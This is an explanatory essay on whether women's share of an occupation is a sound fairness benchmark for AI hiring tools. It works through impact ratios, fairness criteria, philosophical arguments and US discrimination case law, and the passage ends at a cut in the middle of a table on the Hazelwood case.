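# The real-world share of women in an occupation as a fairness benchmark for AI-assisted hiring

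## What is being compared when a hiring tool is called fair to women

AI-assisted hiring is the use of software, increasingly machine learning, to find, screen and rank people for jobs. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites one count of more than 250 AI tools for human resources and puts the average job posting at more than 100 candidates, more than most hiring managers want to review. Regulators, researchers and employers now routinely ask whether these tools treat women fairly.

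Judging whether a hiring tool is fair to women requires a comparison. Ten women on a shortlist of 100 could be a good or a bad result, depending on the benchmark. The benchmark might be 50%, women's share of applicants, their share of people with the right skills, or their share of people now working in the occupation, which is called the *occupational base rate*. Governments publish the base rate for hundreds of jobs, so it is often the easiest to get, but it is only indirectly related to what the tool does.

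In a hypothetical example, two employers are hiring for the same job, in an occupation where women make up 20% of workers. Employer A receives applications from 300 women and 700 men, and its tool shortlists 20 women and 80 men. Employer B receives applications from 100 women and 900 men, and its tool shortlists 10 women and 90 men.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of applicants | 30% | 10% |
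| Women's share of the shortlist | 20% | 10% |
| Fraction of women shortlisted | 6.7% | 10% |
| Fraction of men shortlisted | 11.4% | 10% |
| Women's fraction over men's | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Shortlist share minus applicant share | −10 points | 0 |
| Shortlist share minus occupational base rate | 0 | −10 points |

A's shortlist has the same share of women as the occupation, but men who applied there were 71% more likely to be shortlisted than women. At B, women and men were equally likely to be shortlisted, but the shortlist has half the occupation's share of women. An auditor who looks only at the occupational base rate would pass A and flag B, while one who compares only men's and women's chances of being shortlisted would flag A and pass B.

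### Shares and rates

The two auditors disagree because they are measuring different quantities. A *selection rate* is the fraction of a group's applicants who pass a given hiring stage. At A, 20 of the 300 women who applied passed, so their selection rate is 6.7%. Women's *share of those selected* is the number of women on the shortlist divided by everyone on it, regardless of how many people applied.

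The *impact ratio* is women's selection rate divided by men's, which is 0.58 at A and 1.00 at B. A US rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The federal guidelines that contain this rule may be rescinded. A proposal to do so has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

A short formula connects the share to the rates. Let *a* be women's share of applicants (the *applicant pool*), *s* their share of the shortlist and *r* the impact ratio. The number of women on the shortlist is the number who applied times their selection rate, and the same holds for men. Dividing one by the other gives

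s / (1 − s) = r × a / (1 − a)

The ratio of women to men on the shortlist equals the ratio among applicants times the impact ratio. At A, that is 300/700 × 0.583 = 0.25, or 20 women to 80 men.

The formula also shows how unequal selection rates must be for a shortlist to match the occupation. For B to reach 20%, its tool would have to pick 20 of the 100 women and 80 of the 900 men, which are selection rates of 20% and 8.9% and an impact ratio of 2.25 in women's favour. If A's tool selected women and men at the same rate, it would shortlist 30 women, putting their share ten percentage points above their share of the occupation. However well a tool is engineered, it can select women and men at equal rates and also match the occupation only when women's share of applicants equals their share of the occupation.

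The *representation gap* is the difference between women's share of those selected and their share of a chosen comparison group. It means little unless the group is named. A's gap is zero compared with the occupation, ten points compared with its applicants and thirty points compared with an even split between women and men.

None of this yet touches on who could do the job. The *qualified pool* consists of the people in the relevant labour market who have the skills the job requires, whether or not they applied. Some of them are among the applicants, and counting only those can reverse the picture. Suppose that 150 of A's 300 women and 600 of its 700 men meet the requirements, and that both tools shortlist only people who do. A's tool then selects 13.3% of the qualified applicants of each sex. Suppose that at B, 40 of the 100 women and 180 of the 900 men meet them. B's tool then selects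 25% of the qualified women and 50% of the qualified men, and the equal overall rates were hiding a large difference. These are invented numbers, but nothing in the original example rules them out. An impact ratio of 0.58 is a good reason to look harder at A, and a ratio of 1.00 is a weaker reason to stop looking at B than it first appears. (It also matters who wrote the requirements and whether the job really needs them.)

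### Treatment, impact and the pipeline

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of her sex, as when the same application would have done better under a man's name. *Disparate impact* means that a requirement or score that doesn't mention sex screens out women at a higher rate than men, and the needs of the job don't adequately justify it. A filter that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment could have a disparate impact even if nobody who wrote it was thinking about women.

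A disparate impact complaint begins with a figure like A's ratio of 0.58. Neither that ratio nor B's 1.00 shows whether there was disparate treatment. Fabris and colleagues point out that discrimination caused directly by an attribute such as sex is hard to prove, because the test has to vary that attribute while holding everything else as constant as possible. The ratios don't provide such a test because they are calculated only from counts of who applied and who got through.

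B can answer complaints about its shortlist by pointing out that only one applicant in ten was a woman. This is a *pipeline explanation*, the claim that a representation gap arises before the employer decides, because fewer women train for the job or apply for it. It accurately describes B's tool, since selecting men and women at the same rate from that pool produces a shortlist that is 10% women.

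A shortage of trained women is less convincing as an explanation for the whole gap, because women hold 20% of the jobs in this occupation but made up only 10% of B's applicants. The low share of women among applicants probably has a cause closer to B, such as its location, its pay, its reputation, where it advertised, or which women in the occupation were looking for a new job that month. Here the occupational base rate is informative about the stage before the tool ran.

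### Where software enters hiring, and who decides

A hiring tool is usually several tools, controlled by different people. Fabris and colleagues divide algorithmic hiring into four stages: sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation. The comparison an auditor can make depends on the stage.

Sourcing begins when the employer writes a job advertisement, sometimes with a language model, and chooses where to run it. On many platforms, a delivery algorithm then determines who sees the advertisement, and those people decide whether to apply. The employer's records start only after people apply, so selection rates don't include women who never saw the advertisement.

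Sourcing also includes search. A recruiter enters criteria such as skills, location and industry, an algorithm ranks the matching profiles, and the recruiter decides whom to contact. The people in those results may not have applied for anything. To calculate a selection rate at this stage, an auditor must choose a substitute for the applicant pool, most naturally everyone whose profile matched the search.

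Screening cuts a large pool of applicants down to a manageable one. Questionnaires remove people who lack a driving licence or put those with more experience first. Chatbots ask basic questions. CV scoring, which Fabris and colleagues place mainly in sourcing, is often used here too. Some vendors have candidates play games, then use models either to estimate their competencies or to measure how closely they resemble desirable candidates, such as current employees. Measuring resemblance is suspect in an occupation that is 80% male, because it can bring the occupation's gender mix into the score even if nobody entered gender as a variable. The employer generally sets the requirements and the cut-off at this stage, while the vendor has already made most of the choices about how the model works.

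Many of these tools rank candidates and leave the cutoff to a recruiter, so the selection rate depends on how far down the list the recruiter reads. A ranking could have an impact ratio near 1 for its top 100 names but a much lower one for its top 10. If recruiters rarely look past the tenth name, the top-10 ratio better reflects the ranking's effect on candidates.

Interview scoring uses video recordings of candidates answering a fixed set of questions. A model infers personality traits or "hireability" from their facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice. A hiring manager may weigh the score against other evidence or invite everyone above a threshold. If the manager invites everyone above a threshold, the person who set it made the decision, perhaps months earlier.

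At the selection stage, people interview candidates and choose whom to hire, while software helps with background checks and estimates which salary offer a candidate would accept. Evaluation comes after hiring, but it affects later hiring because sourcing and screening models are trained to predict performance ratings and length of tenure. A manager's biased ratings this year can therefore affect how candidates are ranked in two years.

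Small differences compound across stages. If women pass each of three successive stages at 90% of men's rate, each stage meets the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it, with an impact ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Early rejections also change who is compared later. A video interview model that gives women and men similar scores will look fair however many women the CV filter removed, because those women are missing from the interview data.

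### How uneven occupations are

The two-employer example used 20% because that is close to the real figure for software developers in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes women's share of employment for several hundred detailed occupations. These are averages for 2025:

| Occupation | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 3.1% |
| Software developers | 20.3% |
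| Surgeons | 25.9% |
| Lawyers | 42.9% |
| Elementary and middle school teachers | 79.2% |
| Registered nurses | 87.3% |
| Childcare workers | 93.2% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no separate category for nannies, and the nearest is childcare workers. Its overall counts show that women were about 47% of employed people in 2025, so a benchmark of half is slightly above their share of the workforce. The 2025 averages cover only eleven months because the federal shutdown stopped data collection that October. The Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026) warns in a fact sheet on occupational pay that the averages are therefore not strictly comparable with other years.

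Because the share of women varies so widely between occupations, a shortlist with no women is much more likely to occur by chance in some jobs than in others. Ten people drawn at random from working plumbers would include no women about 73% of the time. The figure is about 10% for ten software developers and close to zero for ten registered nurses.

The benchmark also depends on which occupation in the table an employer picks. A company hiring for a loosely defined software job could choose information security analysts (15.9% women), computer programmers (18.5%), software developers (20.3%), web developers (36.8%), computer systems analysts (44.0%) or software quality assurance testers (50.6%). The broad group that contains them all, computer and mathematical occupations, is 27.5% women. For a job that mixes programming and testing, the choice of occupation could affect the result of the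 comparison more than anything the tool did.

The same problem arises between specialties within medicine. *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports that women are 57% of obstetrician-gynaecologists in the United States and 5.3% of orthopaedic surgeons. An orthopaedic department that took its benchmark from surgeons in general would be using a figure about five times the share in its own specialty. Many small occupations have no figure, because the Bureau's table leaves the percentages blank for those with fewer than about 50,000 workers, such as actuaries.

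### Where the occupational share already serves as a yardstick

Peng and colleagues use the occupational base rate as one of the baselines in their experiments on how people choose from a *candidate slate*, the short list that a tool shows to a recruiter. They call this rate the "world distribution" and treat it as a measure of the labour pool available for hire. They distinguish three sources of a skewed result: the world distribution itself, the algorithm that builds the slate and the person who chooses from it.

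They define a system as biased, however, when its output favours one gender in a way that does not correspond to the gender mix of its input, so the definition does not use the occupational share. By that standard A's tool is biased, because women made up 30% of its input and 20% of its output, while B's tool is not. They add that the definition does not include any notion of fairness or justice. This caution seems right, because a tool that reproduced the gender mix of a distorted pool would count as unbiased.

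Researchers also use the occupational share to test language models. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to write short stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts did not state the worker's gender. A second model classified the gender of each character. On stories whose prompts did state a gender, its classifications matched the stated gender 90.5% of the time. The researchers then compared the share of female characters with the Bureau's 2025 figures.

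The stories had a higher share of women than the real workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Further training widened the difference. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences between answers, and 3.14 times after a final round of reinforcement learning.

The occupational share is a sensible benchmark for how a model portrays an occupation, although job titles can match the statistical categories only loosely. Gadhia and colleagues, for example, compare "scientist" with all life, physical and social science occupations, where 49.4% of workers are women, but the share among chemists and materials scientists, who are part of that group, is 31.1%. Comparing a model's stories with the occupational share reveals much less about hiring, because the stories have no applicant pool, selection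 rate or impact ratio. A model that generates too many female software developers in stories might still score a real woman's CV lower than, higher than or the same as an identical one from a man, so its scoring has to be tested separately.

Workforce targets affect employers most immediately. An employer compares the share of women in a job category with an outside figure, and if its own share is lower, it may set a numerical goal. In this "underutilization analysis," the outside figure is often an estimate of the share of women among people with the required skills, so it is closer to the qualified pool than to the raw occupational base rate. However, the estimate is often based partly on occupational statistics.

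This practice now carries legal risk in the United States. Minnesota law requires numerical goals and underutilization analysis, and JD Supra's *EEOC Consolidates Power, Signaling Aggressive, ‘America First’ Agenda Enforcement* describes a complaint alleging that these requirements are unlawful discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has also rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective July 6, 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can therefore no longer defend themselves against a discrimination claim by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

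## Choosing the comparison group: arguments for and against the occupational share

An employer that compares its shortlist with an outside figure makes an assumption about who should have been on it. If the job is software development and the figure is 20%, the employer assumes that the people now doing the job are a fair sample of the people it could hire. Using 50%, or the share of women among applicants, reflects a different assumption. These assumptions are partly factual and partly moral, and they determine whether the shortlists of Employers A and B are judged fair.

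### Five benchmarks and their assumptions

A benchmark of 50% women is the most demanding one in a mostly male occupation. An auditor who uses it as a test of fairness believes either that women and men would be equally able and willing to do the job if nobody had treated either group unfairly, or that employers should ignore any difference that remains. By this standard, a shortlist with 20% women is unfair whether the cause is the tool, the employer, universities or primary schooling, so the benchmark is more useful for judging a society than for judging hiring software.

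An auditor who uses the occupational base rate assumes that today's workforce has about the same mix of women and men as the people available for the job. A shortlist with a smaller share of women than the workforce then looks unfair, and a consistent auditor would also object to one with a smaller share of men.

Using the qualified pool as the comparison group requires no assumption about the current workforce, but someone has to decide what "qualified" means. If the definition unnecessarily requires unbroken employment, it leaves out women who took time off to raise children, and a comparison with the pool won't reveal that they are missing.

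Using the applicant pool as the benchmark for a shortlist means requiring an impact ratio of 1. Computer scientists call this *statistical parity* or *independence*, because the probability of selection doesn't depend on the applicant's group. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) describes the four-fifths rule as a version of it with some leeway, and cites research showing that vendors of hiring tools treat this rule of thumb as a hard constraint. An auditor who requires independence assumes that the women and men who applied are equally suitable on average, or that the employer should treat them as if they were.

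Finally, an auditor can compare the tool's *true positive rate*, the fraction of qualified applicants it passes, for women and men. A stricter version also compares how often the tool passes unqualified women and men. By this standard, a tool that rejects a larger fraction of qualified women than of qualified men is unfair whatever the share of women on its shortlist, and a shortlist with very few women can be fair if few qualified women applied. The auditor needs a way to determine who is qualified without relying on the tool's own score.

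These standards conflict even when a tool has the same error rates for women and men. In the version of Employer A where 150 of the 300 women and 600 of the 700 men meet the requirements, suppose a first filter passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, regardless of sex. It passes 150 women and 500 men, so the impact ratio is 0.70, which is below four-fifths. Of those who pass, 80% of the women are qualified, compared with 96% of the men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* sets out the general result: when groups differ in how often they have the trait of interest, only a perfectly accurate tool can have both equal error rates and scores that are equally predictive for each group.

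Some philosophers respond by picking one criterion. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) defends equal predictive value as the only test of procedural fairness and treats the distribution of jobs as a separate question of justice. The filter at A also fails that test, but in the opposite direction, because women get through on weaker evidence than men, although less often.

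### How far a tool must tilt to match each benchmark

Let odds(x) stand for x / (1 − x), so that a share of 20% has odds of 0.25, or one woman for every four men. The earlier formula linking women's share of the shortlist (*s*), their share of applicants (*a*) and the impact ratio (*r*) then becomes

odds(s) = r × odds(a)

A shortlist therefore matches a benchmark *b* only if

r = odds(b) / odds(a)

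The table applies this to the two employers, whose actual impact ratios are 0.58 and 1.00. The row for qualified applicants uses the invented counts from earlier (150 women and 600 men at A, 40 women and 180 men at B). The 25% for the wider qualified pool is also invented.

| Benchmark | Target share at A | Target share at B | Impact ratio needed at A | Impact ratio needed at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
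| Half | 50% | 50% | 2.33 | 9.00 |
| Occupational base rate | 20% | 20% | 0.58 | 2.25 |
| Qualified pool | 25% | 25% | 0.78 | 3.00 |
| Applicant pool | 30% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal true positive rates | 20% | 18.2% | 0.58 | 2.00 |

If an occupation is 20% women, a hiring tool can match that share and satisfy the four-fifths rule for both sexes only when women make up between 16.7% and 23.8% of applicants. Outside that range, matching the occupational share means selecting one sex at less than 80% of the other's rate.

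Rearranging the formula shows what a comparison with the occupation actually measures:

odds(s) / odds(b) = r × odds(a) / odds(b)

The left side compares the shortlist with the occupation. On the right, *r* describes the tool, and the other fraction describes recruitment by comparing the applicants with the occupation. At A, *r* is 0.58 and the recruitment fraction is 1.71, so their product is 1. A attracted 71% more women per man than the occupation contains, and its tool then removed the whole surplus. At B, *r* is 1.00 and the recruitment fraction is 0.44. An auditor who sees only the product can't distinguish an employer with no disparities from one whose recruitment and tool disparities cancel out.

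### The case for the base rate

Researchers use the base rate more often than they argue for it, but there is a good case for it.

One argument for the occupational share is that employers can usually meet it. B would need 50 women to fill half its shortlist of 100, but only 40 of the women who applied meet the requirements. To match the occupational share of 20%, it needs 20. The United States has about 31 male plumbers for every female one, so plumbing firms could not all have half-female shortlists unless the same few women appeared on nearly all of them. Peng and colleagues showed participants half-female slates of fictional plumbers, and acknowledge that the shortage of women would rule this out in real hiring. By contrast, all employers can match the occupational share at the same time, because it is their average. An employer that exceeds it by hiring experienced women away from competitors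 lowers the competitors' shares.

The occupational share is also available to people outside the company. Employers hold the applicant records, so a journalist or a rejected candidate often can't calculate an impact ratio. The share can also be used where there are no applicants, which may be the case with a search tool and is the case with a language model that invents workers. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) audits the personas that four such models produced for 41 occupations. It regresses the gender and race shares among the personas on the official US shares. The intercept shows whether a model over- or under-represents a group overall, and the slope shows whether it exaggerates the differences between occupations (above 1) or flattens them (below 1).

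One problem with using the applicant pool as a benchmark is that employers partly control who applies. Employer B's benchmark falls to 10% when it puts women off applying, and employer A's rises to 30% when it advertises widely to women. An employer that cared only about its impact ratio could improve it by discouraging all but the strongest women from applying. No single employer can change the occupational share much, so using that share as the benchmark can reveal a problem at B that its impact ratio of 1.00 does not.

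The base rate may even be a better guide than the applicant pool to who can do the job. Under the invented qualification counts, equal treatment of qualified applicants would produce shortlists with 20% women at A and 18.2% at B. An auditor using the base rate would expect 20% at both and judge both roughly correctly, while an auditor using selection rates would wrongly suspect A and clear B. Real applicant pools can mislead in the same way. Online applications take little effort, so a pool can contain many people who have no realistic chance, and their gender mix reveals little about the mix of good candidates. Everyone counted in the occupation has at least been hired to do the work or is self-employed in it.

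But the conclusion reverses if all 1,000 applicants to A could do the job. A's tool would then be passing over capable women at a much higher rate than capable men, yet it would still pass when judged against the base rate. So the argument supports the base rate as a stand-in only when nobody knows who is qualified.

The principle of "base rate tracking" supports the occupational share less than its name suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this proposal by the philosopher Eva, which requires a group's average score to match how common the predicted trait is in that group. At A, where half the women and 86% of the men are qualified, the average scores should be 0.50 and 0.86. These are the rates of qualification among the women and men scored. Women's share of an occupation is a different quantity, and it doesn't determine either group's average score. The principle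 is also open to dispute. Airports screen everyone's bags although passengers differ in risk, and many people regard that uniform treatment as the fair option.

### Whether matching 20% keeps an occupation at 20%

If every employer adopted the base rate as its hiring target, the share of women in an occupation could stay fixed however many women trained for the job. For example, if women make up 20% of an occupation of constant size, and women and men leave at the same rate, filling the vacancies with 20% women will keep the share at 20%. Updating the benchmark annually makes no difference, because each new benchmark reflects hiring done to match the old one.

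If women instead make up 35% of the people hired, their share after *n* years is

share = 35% − 15% × 0.9ⁿ

because each year's turnover closes a tenth of the remaining gap.

| Years | Hiring at 20% | Hiring at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 26.1% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 20.0% | 33.2% |

Even at the higher hiring rate, women's share of the occupation takes ten years to reach about 30%. That share therefore lags behind changes in who enters the occupation, and a hiring target based on it prevents those changes.

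Fabris and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop that operates without an explicit target. Employers treat prior experience as a basic predictor of suitability, so current job segregation affects future hiring. A tool that rewards experience in a mostly male occupation will already lean towards the existing mix of men and women, and an auditor who checks its output against that mix will find nothing wrong.

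There are two reasonable replies. First, employers in an occupation don't all hire the same way. If half the vacancies went to employers that match the current base rate and half to employers that hire 35% women, the share after ten years would be about 26%, so the matching employers would slow the change without stopping it. Second, "turnover" in this example has to mean leaving the occupation. When a developer moves from one company to another, the occupation's share of women stays the same, whoever gets the job. For posts that require several years' experience, most plausible candidates are already in the occupation, so comparing a shortlist with them doesn't keep that share from changing.

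The remaining case is entry-level hiring. If the 35% figure were real, I would expect the objection to be decisive there, except that its force can be quantified.

Suppose women make up 20% of an occupation but 35% of entry-level applicants, and are as well qualified as the men who apply. A shortlist that is 20% women would match the occupational share, even though the tool selected women at 0.46 times the rate of men.

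### Age, experience and women who left

The people working in an occupation entered it over about forty years. Suppose that a third of them have less than ten years in it, a third have ten to twenty-five, and a third have more, and that women are 30%, 20% and 10% of these groups. The base rate is then 20%, but the relevant share is closer to 30% for a graduate job and closer to 10% for a senior job that needs very long experience. If applicants resemble those groups, matching 20% gives an impact ratio of 0.58 for the graduate job and 2.25 for the senior one, the same two ratios as at A and B. The benchmark is too low for the graduate job, too high for the senior one, and exactly right only for a job whose applicants resemble the middle group.

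An employer can deal with most of this by using the share of women among people at the right career stage. But doing so brings the benchmark closer to the qualified pool, and an employer that adjusts the occupational share more carefully loses more of the convenience of using a published number.

Unequal departure causes a subtler problem. If women and men leave at different rates, an occupation of constant size settles where

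odds(share in the occupation) = odds(share of entrants) × men's leaving rate / women's leaving rate

If 35% of entrants to an occupation are women, and women leave at twice the rate of men, the share of women in the occupation settles at about 21%. A share near 20% can therefore result from a shortage of female trainees, or from employers failing to keep the many women who enter. In the second case, an employer that cites the share as a limit on supply is partly describing its industry's poor record on retention. Some of the women who left still have the skills and would return for a better job, so they are part of the qualified pool even though the occupational share excludes them.

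### Floors, targets and ceilings

A base-rate target restricts whichever sex is in the minority. Women are 3.1% of plumbers, so a plumbing firm with 10% women among its applicants would match the occupation by selecting women at 29% of men's rate. Men are 12.7% of registered nurses, so a hospital with 25% men among its applicants would match the occupation by selecting men at 44% of women's rate. Fabris and colleagues report that most field experiments find discrimination against women in male-dominated jobs and against men in female-dominated ones, so an auditor has most reason to look for unfairness against the minority sex.

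Treating the base rate as a floor that employers may exceed works for only one sex at a time. Women's and men's shares add up to 100%, so if neither may fall below its share of the occupation, both must match it exactly. An auditor could allow a margin on either side, or could apply the floor only to the minority sex. With either change the firm and the hospital still pass, because a floor doesn't measure how many good candidates an employer above it turned away.

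### Whether the qualifications are accurate

Employers infer ability from CVs, test scores and interviews, whereas the argument so far has assumed that an auditor can look up who is qualified. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) bases its account of fairness on the gap between ability and the evidence for it. It distinguishes the *construct space*, which contains the qualities an employer wants to judge, from the *observed space*, which contains the measurements the employer has, and the *decision space*, which contains the outcomes. In the paper's hiring example, knowledge of the job is the construct, years of experience are the observation, and the decision is based on predicted productivity.

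Since nobody can observe the construct space directly, an employer has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues contrast two assumptions:

- *What you see is what you get*: the measurements are accurate. More precisely, the difference between any two people on paper is within a small error of the true difference between them.
- *We're all equal*: women and men (or any other groups) have nearly the same distribution of true ability for the task. If their CVs differ on average, the difference comes from the measurement.

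Each assumption supports a different kind of rule. Friedler and colleagues call a process fair when people with similar true ability receive similar decisions. If the measurements are accurate, an employer can achieve this by treating people with similar CVs similarly, and forcing equal results for the groups would be unfair. They call a process non-discriminatory when the steps from true ability to decision don't push groups apart relative to the distortion within each group. If the groups are equal in true ability, equal results guarantee this, and taking the CVs at face value would discriminate.

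An awkward and probably common case is that the groups do differ in average ability, but the measurements exaggerate the difference. Equal results then disadvantage the group with the higher average ability, while decisions that follow the measurements disadvantage the other group. Friedler and colleagues show that neither rule works under both assumptions. They also prove that a yes-or-no decision can never be perfectly fair in their sense, because any cutoff separates some people who are almost identical, such as the candidates ranked 100th and 101st for A's shortlist.

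Records of who applied and who was shortlisted can't show which assumption is right. A's records show 150 women and 600 men who meet the requirements on paper, and a shortlist of 20 women and 80 men. If the CVs are accurate, the tool selects 13.3% of the qualified applicants of each sex. Now suppose women are qualified as often as men, so that about 257 of the 300 women who applied can do the job, but only 150 have CVs that show it. The tool then selects 7.8% of the qualified women and 13.3% of the qualified men. The records are identical in both cases, and ten times as many applicants would only give more precise estimates of the same proportions.

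*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) makes the same point about predicting reoffending. If police arrest one group more often for the same crime, recorded reoffending is biased, but the true rate usually can't be measured, so the analyst must make an assumption about it. In hiring, later job performance provides some evidence, but employers see it only for the people they hired, and managers may rate women lower than equally good men.

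People sometimes describe this as a clash between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the real disagreement is about the assumptions. If a given CV score is harder for a woman to obtain, then a woman and a man with the same score are not alike, and an adjustment for sex treats like individuals alike. (Whether an employer may lawfully make that adjustment is another matter.)

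Of the five benchmarks, an impact ratio of 1 best fits the belief that applicants are equal in underlying ability, and equal true positive rates require a trustworthy measure of who is qualified. Using the base rate applies a version of "what you see is what you get" to a whole labour market, because it means accepting the present workforce as an accurate picture of who can do the job. *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, a later version of the paper by Friedler and colleagues, states that accepting data in this way implies that "replicating the data as given would be just".

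### Past exclusion and the duty not to make it worse

A CV or skills test can accurately record abilities that were limited by injustice. For example, a test might perfectly measure a 25-year-old woman's programming skills even though her school had steered her away from mathematics. Hertweck and colleagues therefore add a stage before the construct space to represent the potential people are born with. They call whatever causes people with equal potential to develop unequal abilities *life's bias*, and they leave open how much of it is unjust. "We're all equal" can then mean either that women and men have equal potential or that they have equal abilities now. Someone who accepts only the first claim could reasonably hope that women will make up half of the occupation, but half would be a poor estimate of their share of this year's qualified candidates.

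In the view of Hertweck and colleagues, the history of the applicants' abilities is not enough to settle which measure of fairness an employer should use. They use two counterexamples to reject, as a universal rule, the idea that employers should equalise selection rates if, and only if, differences in CVs come from injustice or mismeasurement.

The history may still give an employer a reason to act differently. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that people have a moral reason not to *compound* an earlier injustice. On her account, an employer does this when it takes the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for a decision, and the decision makes the victim's harm worse. In one example, Aliyah lacks the skills employers want because her schools were unjustly underfunded. An employer that rejects her for lacking them chose the hiring criteria and bears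 some responsibility for extending the harm, even though it didn't cause the original injustice.

More accurate data would not solve Aliyah's problem. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, as when sexist managers underrate women, from injustice that creates the facts that accurate data record. Better measurement fixes only the first problem. Hellman also thinks an employer can act on reasonable evidence, without proof, that injustice caused a difference, though weaker evidence gives a weaker reason to act.

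Because employers also have good reasons to want skilled staff, Hellman accepts that the duty may change the outcome only for candidates who are slightly less qualified than their competitors. The objection is therefore stronger against some uses of the base rate than others. An employer that rejects an unskilled woman can weigh its need for skill against the duty. But that need gives an employer no reason to stop at 20% women when equally skilled women remain in the pool. If past exclusion explains the 20%, stopping there extends that exclusion without making the staff more competent.

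Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding an injustice is a distinct wrong. He argues that much of the unease about Hellman's cases comes from the general badness of adding burdens to people who are already worse off through no fault of their own, whether or not injustice is the cause. Some of it comes from what the decision expresses, since someone who profits from an unjust pattern can appear comfortable with it. He imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice and loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. The decision seems objectionable in the same way, even though it does not compound an injustice against her. The same could be true of a woman who had every encouragement to become a developer and then applied to an employer that considered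 20% women enough.

Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* summarises a related conclusion by the political philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. He thinks a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains the intuitions better, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate oneself in injustice.

Eidelson's own objection is that selection by merit will usually reproduce patterns of inequality that follow a visible trait such as sex, including women's tendency to hold lower-status jobs. Under such inequality, employers learn to use sex as a clue to ability, people in the disfavoured group see less point in acquiring the skills, and the clue becomes more accurate. He would object even if an all-knowing employer picked the people who would in fact perform best. Real predictions make the problem worse, because strong candidates from a disadvantaged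 group tend to resemble past high performers less and so seem riskier to hire. The stock-and-turnover example shows that inequality can persist even without any change in behaviour.

These theories disagree about the pipeline explanation. Suppose that few women apply to B because few trained as developers, and that women chose freely whether to train. (Hellman suspects that steering plays a part in such choices.) Her principle then gives B no reason to act, although she leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune that injustice didn't cause. Eidelson's argument is as strong as before, because it depends on the harm the pattern does now, not on how it arose. But it applies only if hiring more women would weaken the pattern, and placing people in jobs where they are likely to fail could strengthen it. So his argument favours going above 20% in a well-paid, mostly male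 occupation, but to decide how far above, B needs to estimate the qualified pool, including how many women could do the job well today.

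## What courts and regulators accept as the comparison

US courts have argued about comparison groups since the 1970s, and the group they accept depends on the skills the job needs and what the claimant is trying to prove. Most cases arise under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII doesn't require an employer to prefer any group because of an imbalance between its workforce and the community or the available labour force. An employer therefore doesn't break the law just by having a workforce that is 10% women in an occupation that is 20% women, though the gap can be evidence of unlawful discrimination.

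### Population figures and easily learned jobs

In the Supreme Court case *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a trucking company of a "pattern or practice" of disparate treatment, meaning that discrimination was its standard way of operating. About 5% of the company's 6,472 employees were Black, but only 8 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers were. All 57 long-distance drivers at its Atlanta terminal were white, in a metropolitan area whose population was 22% Black. If the company had picked 57 people at random from the area's population, the chance of picking no Black people would have been less than one in a million.

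The Supreme Court accepted this comparison with the general population. It reasoned that an employer that doesn't discriminate will usually, over time, have a workforce roughly like the community it hires from. The employer can rebut this by showing, for example, that the numbers are small or that the population differs from the pool of qualified applicants. The government also presented testimony about more than 40 specific incidents, which, in the Court's words, "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life."

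Later that year the Court explained that population figures had worked for truck drivers because many people can drive a truck or learn to fairly easily. When a job needs special qualifications, a comparison with the general population may prove little. By that reasoning, a benchmark of about half women could be useful evidence for a warehouse job but would be very weak evidence for a software developer job.

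### How one city changed the result in Hazelwood

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a race discrimination case about teachers in the suburbs of St. Louis, the trial court had compared the Black share of the district's teachers with the Black share of its pupils, about 2%, and had seen no problem. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison and held that the right one was with qualified public school teachers in the relevant labour market. For a job that requires certification, that benchmark is close to the occupation's base rate in the local area.

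The parties disagreed about which area to use for the comparison. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in St. Louis city and county together, but 5.7% in the county alone. The city had a policy of trying to keep its teaching staff 50% Black, and the district argued that this distorted the combined figure.

In the two school years after Title VII began to cover public employers, Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black. The Court used standard deviations to judge whether chance could explain the shortfall. If an employer makes *n* hires from a market in which a share *p* of qualified people belong to a group, the expected number from that group is *np*, and the standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). In an earlier case about jury selection, the Court had suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation. The first and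 last rows below use the two figures in dispute, and the other rows use values between them.

| Benchmark | Expected Black hires | Actual | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
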